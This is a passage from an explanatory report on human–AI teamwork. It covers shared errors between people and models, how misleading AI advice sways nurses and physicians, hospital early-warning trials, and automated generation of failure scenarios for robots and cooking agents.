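A developer might try to reduce shared errors by telling the model to think differently from people. Byun and Wilder tried several such prompts. They asked the model to predict the human error and correct for it, to avoid the reasoning a person had given, or to make a contrarian forecast. In other prompts, they withheld background information.

| Prompt | Correlation, ForecastBench | Correlation, social science |
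|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.963 | 0.216 |
| Correct the human error | 0.995 | 0.175 |
| Avoid the model's own first reasoning | 0.966 | 0.213 |
| Avoid the person's reasoning | 0.985 | not tested |
| Withhold background | 0.967 | not tested |
| Contrarian | 0.498 | −0.338 |

The correlation was negative in only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and dataset, the contrarian prompt on the social science experiments. That prompt asked the model for an "unreasonable" prediction in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. It raised the mean squared error of the model's own forecasts from 0.0285 to 0.0351. Even so, the combined forecast improved on the person's adjusted forecast by about 6%, compared with about 3% under the ordinary prompt.

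A less accurate model can therefore be a slightly better partner, but one success in 12 is weak support for using prompts this way. Byun and Wilder conclude that developers would need to train models to supply what people lack.

### Counting the same evidence twice

So far, we have assumed that a good rule combines the person's view with the AI's. People who combine the two themselves often do worse than such a rule because of correlation neglect, which means they treat shared evidence as independent. The nurse who counts a fast pulse twice makes this mistake.

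*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. A person with one flag has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, and a person with two independent flags has an 83.1% chance. But if the AI has only reread the test result that led the doctor to flag the patient, its flag adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who neglects this overlap would put the chance at 83.1%, even though most such patients don't have the disease.

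In their general model, the world contains many small clues, and the person and the AI each average the ones they see. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how precise each source is but treats them as independent. Precision is one divided by the variance of a source's noise. If τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H the person's and τ_A the AI's, and T is their sum, the person's expected squared error with the AI is

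1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first term would be the whole error if the sources really were independent. The second is the error that overlap adds. Suppose τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the overlap is 70%. The person's error without the AI is then 0.5.

| AI precision | AI alone | Person who double-counts | Person who allows for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.512 | 0.486 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.459 |
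| 1.4 | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.416 |

The person who double-counts does worse with the weakest AI than with no AI. With the middle one, the team does better than either the person or the AI alone, and with the strongest, the hospital would do better to use the AI alone. A person who allows for the overlap benefits from all three AIs.

Amin and colleagues prove that below 50% overlap, even a weak AI helps someone who double-counts. Above 50%, the AI helps only if it is precise enough. Above a second cutoff, 75% in this example, the team never outperforms both the person and the AI.

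These cutoffs depend on clues that follow a bell curve, squared error, and a person who knows both precisions exactly but never learns about the overlap. Amin and colleagues haven't tested the cutoffs on data and leave measuring the overlap to future work. Earlier experiments, including one with radiologists that they cite, do provide evidence of the underlying bias. The 50% line is therefore a reason to check what evidence an AI uses, but a hospital couldn't apply it as a threshold.

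### What can correct a shared error

Better reliance can't correct the errors that people and models share. In the data from Shi and colleagues, someone who always knew whether to follow the committee or Sonnet would have been right on 78.0% of the questions, because both were wrong on the other 22.0%. Real selection methods were much less accurate than that. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing, even the best method for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the more accurate source alone.

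New information can help if it addresses the cause of the error. A sharper photograph helps when the error comes from blur, and a blood test might reveal a decline that neither a nurse nor an early warning score could detect. Asking the same model to explain its answer adds no new evidence about the patient.

A third judge helps only if that judge is right where the first two are wrong. A second model is often a poor choice because its errors can overlap heavily with the first model's. If two models each err on 10% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second is right on only 36% of the cases the first gets wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so the models a team is most likely to choose may add the least. On yes/no questions, two judges who are both wrong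 always agree, so a third judge who settles only disagreements never sees their shared errors. Someone also has to review a sample of the cases where the first two agree.

The team can also abstain and either pass the case on or wait. In the example with blurred photographs, abstaining on the blurred fifth would avoid 6.4 of the 6.5 percentage points of shared error, but it would also set aside many photographs that the AI would have classified correctly.

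Abstaining is harder when the difficult cases look no different from the rest. Shi and colleagues tested how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73, Gemini's scored 0.68, and agreement within the human committee scored 0.64. Abstaining based on these signals would catch some shared errors but miss those where a misleading cue had made both the people and the model confident.

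## Testing people with AI advice that is right, mediocre and wrong

Ordinary trials include too few cases where the AI gives bad advice, but researchers can fix this by choosing the cases themselves. They then show every participant some good, some mediocre and some badly misleading advice, and report the results for each kind separately.

In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) propose, as a minimum standard, that developers measure people and the AI together on challenging cases that bring out strong, mediocre and poor AI performance. They do this with Joint Activity Testing, a method from the Cognitive Systems Engineering Laboratory (CSEL) at Ohio State University.

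### How Joint Activity Testing works

The tester first collects cases of increasing difficulty from the field. For a hospital ward, these might range from a patient in obvious distress to one whose pulse has risen slowly over several hours. The cases that are hard for a nurse are not always the same as those that are hard for an algorithm, so the set needs both.

The tester also makes sure the AI's output on these cases ranges from right to badly misleading. The cases themselves bring out the errors, so they are mistakes the algorithm really makes rather than ones a researcher wrote for it.

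People then work through the cases with and without the AI. The tester needs the results without the AI to distinguish errors the AI caused from errors that people and the AI each make on their own.

Finally, the tester plots the team's performance against the level of challenge. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls these plots Joint Performance Graphs and says they cover efficiency as well as accuracy. The shape of the curve matters more than its average height, because two teams could have the same average even if one gets steadily worse as cases get harder and the other does well up to a point and then collapses. The university calls this kind of collapse brittleness.

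Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, trace the method to a 2020 conference paper and say they designed it to help predict how a team will respond to untested situations. By October 2021 the laboratory had used it in four domains, according to CSEL's *Joint Activity Testing*. Extending a curve beyond the tested cases is reasonable if the untested cases are just harder versions of the same thing, but much less reliable if they are hard in a new way, because the graph doesn't represent that kind of difficulty.

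### The experiment with nurses

Morey and colleagues tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses on ten past intensive-care cases. They rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients having an emergency and low concern for the others.

There were four displays. The first had no AI. The second gave the AI's predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention. The third showed the patient's vital signs with AI annotations highlighting the relevant data, and the fourth combined the prediction with the annotations.

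This is the experiment in which people did 53% to 67% better with the most correct predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. These are not percentages of right answers. In their article for AI Frontiers, the researchers describe them as the change in concern relative to how well people distinguished emergencies from non-emergencies without AI. On the most direct reading, the calculation for an emergency patient is:

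change = (concern with AI − concern without AI) / (average concern for emergencies − average concern for non-emergencies, both without AI)

For a patient who is not in danger, the sign is reversed, because lower concern is then the better answer.

Suppose people without AI give emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients an average of 4, a gap of 3 points. The figures below are invented, but the best and worst results are close to those in the experiment.

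| Patient | AI's predicted risk | Concern without AI | Concern with AI | Change as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 90% | 7 | 8.8 | 60% better |
| Emergency | 50% | 7 | 6.7 | 10% worse |
| Emergency | 10% | 7 | 3.7 | 110% worse |
| Not an emergency | 10% | 4 | 2.2 | 60% better |
| Not an emergency | 90% | 4 | 7.3 | 110% worse |

A 100% change for the worse means that a misleading prediction shifted people's concern by the full difference between a typical emergency and a typical safe patient. In the third row, people worry less about a patient in an emergency than they would, without AI, about a safe patient.

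The number of induced errors from this fall in concern depends on how concerned people must be before they act. If a nurse calls for help at a concern of 6 or more, the third patient would get help without the AI but not with it. If the nurse calls at 3 or more, the fall doesn't change the decision. The experiment measured concern, so it doesn't show how many wrong decisions people would make on a ward.

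Adding the annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. On their own, the annotations had a similar but weaker effect than the prediction in both directions. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) says more cautiously that explanations did not consistently offset the harm from poor AI performance. These findings do not support the idea that people will spot a bad prediction once they can see the data behind it.

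The result is more troubling because the nurses, working without the algorithm, easily assessed some of the patients it assessed poorly. This low overlap in errors should have helped them catch its mistakes. But when they saw misleading predictions for those patients, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse.

### How wrong advice overturns a right judgement

Morey and colleagues conclude that the AI changed how people thought about the patients, rather than how hard they tried. They reject the obvious explanation that people were lazy and copied the number they saw. Their follow-up analyses suggest that participants did not reliably recognise when the predictions were right or wrong.

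The annotations offer some support for this view. People who saw only highlighted vital signs had no number to copy, yet they still did better when the AI was right and worse when it was misleading. The effect was weaker, so copying could still explain some of the harm when a prediction was shown.

A conscientious person could also give up a right answer by reasoning correctly. Suppose a patient is having an emergency and a nurse is 80% sure of it, which is odds of 4 to 1, but a risk score rates the patient "low risk". The nurse knows that the score gives this rating to 90% of safe patients and only 10% of emergencies, so a low rating is nine times as likely for a safe patient. If the nurse's evidence and the score's are independent, the odds of an emergency fall to 4 to 9, or a 31% chance, and the nurse should now think the patient is probably safe.

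The 10% is the weak point because it is an average over all emergencies. If the score misses half of the emergencies of this type, a low rating should lower the nurse's estimate only to 69%. To resist the advice, the nurse therefore has to know which types of emergency the score tends to miss, as well as how often it fails overall.

Advice can also affect which evidence people look for. AI Frontiers gives the example of a night nurse who sees a "low risk" label, moves on to other patients and misses a slow rise in heart rate. The nurse never forms a judgement for the AI to overturn. The experiment can't show whether advice changed which evidence people looked for, how they weighed it, or both.

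*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to observing changes of mind, because it recorded physicians' answers before and after AI advice. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin conditions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer of CORA, an AI system that runs on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then revise their own. CORA's errors occurred naturally rather than being planted by the researchers.

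Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts make it possible to split that average by whether CORA was right:

| | Decisions | Right before seeing CORA | Right after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| CORA wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

Where CORA was wrong, the physicians gave up 17 of their 48 right answers. Their other 44 answers were also wrong, and they corrected none of them. They also gave up six right answers that CORA agreed with, so people change their minds for other reasons too. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so it's unclear how much of any change was due to CORA.

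Physicians were much more likely to abandon a right answer when a cited passage seemed to support CORA's wrong one, but apparent support also made them much more likely to accept good advice. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the cited passages seemed to support CORA's answer, and in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. When CORA was right, physicians who had been wrong adopted its answer in 77% of cases if a passage seemed to support it and 34% if none did.

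Chanda and colleagues argue that a passage about the right disease or drug can make an answer look verified without establishing that it is correct. Their data fit this, but 23 decisions is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the share who held firm runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not assign the citations at random, so physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been readier to see support for CORA's.

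### Trials with deliberate errors

In randomised trials, researchers can control which advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

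Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three physicians graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing who was in which group.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
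| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These differences are averages over all six cases. If the errors did not lower scores on the three unaltered cases, the reasoning score on the three flawed cases fell by about 28 points.

The trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have alone or only missed the help that the others received. Other experiments included an unaided baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

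The fall was much steeper among radiologists in an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that a new AI had suggested a category for each of 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
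|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a test without wrong suggestions would have missed the difference between them. Experience helped a lot when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced group lost more than a third of its accuracy.

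*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes another randomised trial, which tested a way to reduce the harm. 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases again contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

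The warnings may work less well in practice. Other models have no particular reason to repeat an error that researchers plant in ChatGPT's recommendation, which makes it easier for them to flag. They are more likely to share an error that ChatGPT makes by itself, because different models' errors overlap heavily. The 7.6 points are also an average across right and wrong recommendations, so part of the gain could come from people trusting good advice more.

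A more general drawback of deliberate errors is that the researchers decide how convincing to make them, which affects how vigilant or gullible the physicians look. Joint Activity Testing and the CORA study avoid this problem by using cases that bring out the AI's own errors, but researchers then have to find enough of these cases.

### Hospitals where warning systems lowered deaths

Given these results, one might expect early warning systems to be dangerous on real wards. The two large hospital studies point the other way.

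Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested a risk score based on nurses' behaviour. Nurses worried about a patient take more measurements and write more notes than the rules require. CONCERN uses these patterns to estimate the risk that the patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours. It updates the estimate every hour and shows it to the patient's nurses, doctors and other prescribers as a green, yellow or red icon.

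The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units in the north-eastern United States to use CONCERN or to continue usual care. The trial ran for a year at each of two health systems, between October 2020 and October 2022, and covered 60,893 hospital stays.

| | CONCERN | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 |
| Deaths as the first bad event | 181 | 265 |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care as the first bad event | 505 | 377 |
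| Average stay, unadjusted | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours |

Adjusted for differences between patients, the risk of death at any given time was 35.6% lower with CONCERN (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). The rate of unplanned transfers to intensive care was 24.9% higher, which Rossetti and colleagues attribute to staff recognising trouble earlier.

The analysis counted only each patient's first bad event, so someone who was transferred to intensive care and then died there was not counted as a death. Extra transfers could therefore lower the death count without saving anyone. This doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because at the raw usual-care rates the CONCERN units would have had about 133 more deaths and only about 58 fewer transfers.

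The second study followed the rollout of the Epic Deterioration Index at 11 hospitals in New Jersey. The index, which comes with the widely used Epic record system, combines vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age into a risk score that it recalculates every 15 minutes. When a patient reached the highest-risk category, the system automatically notified a rapid response team of critical-care staff. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, gives the threshold as a score above 60.

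RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, reports that the death rate among 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% before the rollout to 18.6% after it. The share of their stays with a response team call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not significantly increase.

This is weaker evidence than the CONCERN trial because nobody randomised the hospitals, and other things may have changed in the meantime. The odds of death fell by 24% before adjustment for risk and by 18% after it, so part of the raw improvement came from differences between the patients. The researchers also credit the improvement to a whole package, including staff education, greater awareness and the automatic notifications. In *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*, Southwick (2026) interviews co-author Andy Anderson, who adds that the hospitals organised full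 response teams around the clock and adjusted the alerts so that staff didn't get too many.

The study also provides little evidence about the index's worst mistakes, because it covers only patients whom the index rated as high-risk. It leaves out patients who deteriorated while their scores stayed low, and those are the patients a reassuring score could harm most.

### How both findings can be true

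The hospital studies measured outcomes across a natural mix of patients, while the experiments deliberately included many cases in which the AI was wrong. A tool can do a lot of harm when it is wrong and still help overall if it is wrong rarely enough.

The nurse experiment gives a rough idea of how rarely predictions must mislead for the AI to help on average. Suppose every prediction were either as good as the best ones in the experiment or as misleading as the worst, and a given change in concern mattered equally for every patient. The gains and losses would then balance if 31% to 41% of predictions were misleading, depending on which ends of the reported ranges one uses, and the AI would improve people's ratings on average if fewer were. These figures aren't a safety threshold, because real predictions are often somewhere in between and a missed emergency usually matters more than a needless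 worry. But they do show that the experiment is compatible with a large average benefit.

Ward staff also have more chances to correct a mistake than the experiment's participants, who judged a past case from its record. A response team that answers a false alarm can examine the patient and leave. If the score misses a deterioration, the nurse may still notice it at the next round, and the score may change within the hour. In the CONCERN trial, all the hospitals' existing rules for calling for help stayed in force.

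The way CONCERN uses nurses' knowledge may also matter. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that nurses record their worries but this may not lead to immediate action, and that the score makes those worries visible to the whole team. Much of the score's value could therefore come from alerting doctors to what a nurse has already seen, which is a different task from giving a nurse a second opinion. The score is probably less reliable when no nurse has become worried, because it has less information to use.

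The warning systems may still have harmed some patients. If CONCERN prevented about 133 deaths on balance, it might have prevented 133 and caused none, or prevented 150 and caused 17, and the trial's results would look the same. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers could calculate the score on the usual-care units without showing it to anyone, then compare deaths among patients rated green there and on the CONCERN units, where staff could see the icon. If the green icon falsely reassured staff, patients with that rating would do worse on the CONCERN units.

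### Limits of the method, and the authors' replies

In the nurse experiment, 97% of the participants were students, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to estimate precisely how professionals would do. Morey and colleagues reply that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will benefit from it or recover from its mistakes. The mammogram experiment suggests that experience does help on average, even if it doesn't identify which individuals are safe. The effect among students may therefore be larger than the effect among experienced nurses.

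The small number of patients is a greater weakness than the number of nurses. With 462 participants, the researchers could measure people's reactions to these ten cases quite precisely, but the AI's output was "most misleading" on only a few of them. A peculiarity of one of those patients could strongly affect the result.

The experiment also doesn't establish how often misleading predictions occur, because the researchers chose the cases. They consider choosing the cases a strength because they are looking for rare failures. A hospital could run the AI on its own past records to see how often it is wrong, which needs no human participants, and use Joint Activity Testing to see how people respond when the AI is wrong. Together, these would supply both parts of the split between AI-right and AI-wrong cases, provided the errors in the test resemble those in the records.

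The researchers acknowledge that Joint Activity Testing requires expertise and is slower and more expensive than automated tests of the AI alone. They argue that testing people and AI together is currently the only reliable way to predict how the combination will perform in practice. They present their method as one framework for doing this, and report that each of their tests has revealed significant vulnerabilities. They are developing software and a step-by-step guide to make it easier to use. Ohio State University offers the method for licensing and lists healthcare, defence, aviation, manufacturing and autonomous systems as possible markets. The broadest claims for it, such as its ability to predict rare failures outside the test, therefore come from people with an interest in its adoption. These claims would be more convincing if an independent group had checked such predictions against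 later events.

Morey and colleagues warn that fixing the AI faults these tests reveal is not enough. No test covers every situation, so some faults will remain, and a patch can introduce new ones. They want evaluations to focus on helping professionals recognise unexpected AI failures and recover from them.

This is a good argument against relying on patches alone, but known faults are still worth fixing. If an algorithm regularly misses a certain type of emergency, correcting it means nurses no longer have to catch that error themselves. Training can't prepare people for every failure either. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course in evaluating AI output critically, and the planted errors still lowered their scores.

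## Searching for team failures with test cases and simulated people

Joint Activity Testing starts from cases already known to be difficult. Such cases are harder to list when a person and an AI act at the same time, because each one's actions change the situation the other faces.

Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, gives the example of a robot arm that helps someone steam vegetables. The person empties the boiling water into the sink, and the robot puts the pot back on the stove. The pair does well in a user study. Then someone installs the robot in a home where the stove is far from the sink, and one day the person forgets to empty the pot. The robot reaches out with the full pot and drops it.

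Suppose one home in 50 has such a kitchen and people forget the water once in 200 meals. If the two are unrelated, one meal in 10,000 is dangerous, so a study of a few hundred meals would almost certainly miss the combination, but a researcher who had thought of it could set it up in an afternoon.

Trials with people are also noisy. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, first had people play with their game-playing agents to measure how well the agents coped with unusual situations. The players differed so much that a clear result would have needed huge samples, so the researchers wrote tests by hand instead.

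### Tests for a cooking partner

The idea of using test cases comes from software engineering, where a unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and checks the result against a known right answer. Knott and colleagues applied it to Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In the research version, the players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. The AI cooks learned by reinforcement learning, playing many games with simulated partners (programs that stand in for a human teammate) and adjusting their behaviour to earn more points.

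Some tests put the agent in an odd state where the right move hardly depends on who the partner is. In one, a pot needs an onion, the partner is already holding a plate, and the agent is in the best position to fetch the onion. The agent passes if it fetches it.

Other tests involve an odd partner who is carrying a finished soup and insists on delivering it, even though the agent is blocking the path. The agent passes if it moves out of the way. An agent that has practised only with partners who step aside might wait forever.

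A few tests require memory. The partner stands still, like someone who has left the keyboard. At any one moment this looks the same as a partner who has paused to think, so the agent has to notice that the partner hasn't moved for a while. It passes if it delivers the soup itself.

Knott and colleagues listed situations like these, then kept those in which a person would immediately see the right move. To find more, they also watched trained agents play and deliberately behaved strangely while playing with them. The final suite had ten kinds of situation. Each had several slightly different starting positions, because moving an irrelevant object can change what a learned agent does.

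No trained agent scored above 65%. To check that the tests were fair, the researchers also ran a program that plans its moves with hand-written rules. It scored 86% on the odd states, 95% on the odd partners and 75% on the memory tests. But this program has almost no memory. It only keeps track of whether it has been stuck for some time, and if so, makes random moves. So an agent can apparently pass many of the memory tests without working out what its partner is doing.

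### When test scores and average reward disagree

The researchers also measured each agent's average reward with 20 simulated partners it had not trained with. Ten imitated recorded human play, and the other ten were versions of the planning program with human-like quirks such as slowness or random mistakes.

One change to the training was to start practice games from situations in recorded games between people. This raised the test scores in almost every category, but the average reward stayed the same for agents trained with imitators and fell for agents trained with planners. A developer who looked only at the average would have rejected a change that made the agents more robust.

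Training with a mixture of imitators and planners, rather than imitators alone, raised the average reward but left the test scores about the same. Knott and colleagues attributed this to the 20 partners used to measure the average reward, who were also a mixture of imitators and planners. The average therefore partly measured how closely these partners resembled the training partners, and a developer can't know how closely real users will resemble them.

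The two measures didn't always conflict. Training with many imitators instead of one improved both.

A high test score would not prove that an agent is safe with every partner, because the tests cover only what their designers thought of. They also leave out situations with more than one reasonable move, where much of the difficulty of working together lies. If the partner's hands are empty, for example, the agent could sensibly fetch either an onion or a dish, and the team does badly only if both cooks choose the same one.

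### Letting a program look for failures

A program can search for situations that no designer has imagined, but the results are useful only if it has the right goal. If it looks for the partner who lowers the team's score the most, it will find one who stands in front of the serving hatch all game. No agent could score with that partner, so the result doesn't measure the agent's quality.

In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) looked for a varied collection of failures instead. They tested a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick towards one of two bottles. The robot uses the joystick movements to predict which bottle the person wants, and helps by moving towards the predicted bottle.

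A scenario consists of the positions of the bottles and the path of a simulated user. The path is a straight line to the chosen bottle with five points along it, each of which the program can shift sideways by up to 5 cm. If d₁ to d₅ are these shifts, the user's noise is

noise = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + d₄² + d₅²)

The researchers used an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which works as follows:

1. Divide the conditions of interest into cells. With 25 bands for the distance between the bottles and 100 for the user's noise, there are 2,500 cells. This grid is the archive.
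2. Create 100 scenarios at random.
3. Simulate each scenario, record how long the robot takes to reach the right bottle, up to a limit of 10 seconds, and find the cell it belongs to.
4. Store the scenario if its cell is empty, or if the robot took longer than in the scenario already there.
5. Pick a stored scenario at random, move the bottles and the user's path slightly, and go back to step 3.

An invented run with only four cells shows why the small changes help.

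| Scenario | How the program made it | Cell | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | at random | close bottles, noisy user | 8 s | stored |
| B | at random | distant bottles, steady user | 3 s | stored |
| C | A with less noise | close bottles, steady user | 5 s | stored in an empty cell |
| D | C with one bottle moved behind the other | close bottles, steady user | 10 s (failure) | replaces C |
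| E | B with the bottles moved slightly | distant bottles, steady user | 2.8 s | discarded |

Scenario C led to a failure, though it was not one itself. A search that kept only the worst scenario would have discarded C, because A was worse.

After 10,000 scenarios, MAP-Elites had filled 63% of the 2,500 cells. Random sampling had filled 48%, and an optimiser that looks for the worst scenario overall had filled 39%. Random sampling produces mostly middling users and hardly ever tests the robot with someone who steers almost perfectly, because the chance that all five shifts are within 1 cm of the straight line is 0.2⁵, or about three in 10,000.

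The most surprising failure involved such a user. When one bottle stood closely behind the other and the user wanted the far one, the robot stopped at the near one and stayed there. Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to how the robot scores possible goals. A bottle's score improves sharply when the robot gets close to it, so the robot calculated that the near bottle was almost certainly the target. Its own pull towards that bottle then cancelled out the user's command. When the researchers removed the sharp improvement in score, the robot reached the right bottle.

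The simulated user made this failure look worse than it would be for a person. Its commands became weaker as the arm approached each point on the path, and it never pushed harder when the robot got stuck. A person could have freed the arm by pushing the joystick all the way, but would have had to work against the robot.

The search also found a failure in a simpler method that blends the user's command with the robot's. If the user steers around one side of an obstacle and the robot steers around the other, each path is safe, but the blend hits the obstacle. This is another form of the problem with the driver and the lane-keeping system, and testing the user or the robot alone would not reveal it.

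An archive gives the worst result found for each stated condition, which an average can't do, but it doesn't give the probability of failure. A cell marked as a failure may contain one bad arrangement among thousands of harmless ones, and the search may have missed failures in areas where it found none.

### Predicting outcomes instead of simulating them

Simulating the joystick task takes seconds, but searching 10,000 scenarios is slow when the task is longer. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) studies a longer task, in which a person sticks labels on three packages while a robot stamps them. The robot tries to work out which package the person is heading for and goes to a different one. Each simulation lasts a couple of minutes.

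To save time, they trained a surrogate model, a neural network that predicts a scenario's result without running it. The network first predicts two maps, one of where the person will move in the workspace and one of where the robot will. It then uses both maps to predict how long the job will take and which cell of the archive the scenario belongs to.

The search alternates between the network and the simulator. It first looks for varied scenarios where the network predicts failure, which takes little compute. Another program then makes the layouts valid by moving any misplaced objects as little as possible, and the simulator runs these scenarios in full. The actual results go into the archive and the network's training data. If the network wrongly predicts a failure, the search is likely to select that scenario, and the network is then trained on the correct result from the simulator.

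With the same number of full simulations, this method produced better archives than MAP-Elites on the joystick task and on one version of the packaging task, but there was no significant difference on another version. The surrogate saved computing time only on the packaging task, because on the joystick task running the surrogate took longer than the simulations it replaced.

On the joystick task, the new method also found failures with nearly perfect users and widely separated bottles, where MAP-Elites had found none. A developer who relied on the MAP-Elites results would have thought those conditions were safe.

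### Reproducing the failures with real people

Some failures in simulation came from the simulator rather than the robot. Bhatt and colleagues found that a small error in the simulated arm kept it from reaching certain positions that the real arm could reach, and they corrected the error.

To check the remaining failures, Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some that they had found on a real robot arm, with a person at the joystick. Bhatt and colleagues recreated four scenarios from their archives, with a person copying the simulated user's movements while a camera tracked the person's hand.

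In one of these, the person and the robot had each finished a package. The robot predicted that the person would most likely leave the middle package free, so it set off towards it. The person was going there too, and by the time the robot detected this, it had to travel all the way back to another package. In a different scenario, the robot predicted the person's goal correctly but reached the limit of its joints on the way to its own, and had to stop and plan a new route.

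The demonstrations show that the failures happen on real hardware if a person moves in a certain way, but not how often people move that way or what they would do next if nobody had told them how to behave. Bhatt and colleagues say that a study with people acting freely would need very many participants to observe such rare failures, and would have to protect the participants from unexpected robot movements.

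The archives are already useful for fixing robots. Nikolaidis reports that the team responded to the joystick failures by changing the robot's cost function, after which the robot no longer failed in this way.

### High scores with little cooperation

All these searches need a definition of failure, which is usually slow completion of the task or a low score on it. These measures can miss an agent that ignores its partner, because a capable person may do enough of the work alone to hide the problem.

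Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, developed a measure of how much two players depend on each other. They describe each action by the facts that must be true before it (its preconditions) and the facts it makes true (its effects). Two actions by different players are interdependent if the effects of the earlier one supply preconditions of the later one:

effects(giver's action) ⊆ preconditions(receiver's action)

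If one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, the two actions are interdependent. The measure counts this handover as constructive only if the onion ends up in a soup that meets the goal and the cooks aren't just passing it back and forth.

The researchers tested four published Overcooked agents (COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP) with people in two kitchens. Either player can make a soup alone in the open kitchen, but in the divided kitchen a counter separates the players and they have to pass things across it. The researchers recruited 36 students, five of them for a pilot. The table gives the averages.

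| Agent | Open kitchen: reward | Constructive handovers | Divided kitchen: reward | Constructive handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 56.9 | 11.4 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 44.1 | 8.7 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 35.3 | 7.1 |

The correlation between reward and constructive handovers was only 0.19 in the open kitchen, compared with 0.81 in the divided kitchen. In the open kitchen, the agents failed to take up 70% to 98% of the handovers that people started, compared with 37% to 41% in the divided kitchen.

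The higher correlation is less informative than it looks because reward and handovers are nearly the same quantity in the divided kitchen. Each soup earns 20 points and requires three onions and one dish to be passed across the counter, and every agent's average works out to almost exactly four handovers per soup.

Low interdependence may be sensible. COLE earned the highest reward in the open kitchen when each cook made their own soup. The interdependence measure also counts any onion placed on the counter as an offer, even if the player only wanted to put it down.

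The stronger evidence comes from a scripted partner that only put onions on the counter and depended on the agent to use them. With this partner in the open kitchen, COLE earned 36 points, compared with 120 when it played with a copy of itself. It left 89% of the onions unused. HSP and FCP used none of them and earned nothing. Playing with people had partly hidden this weakness because they could cook for themselves.

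### Newer agents and newer targets

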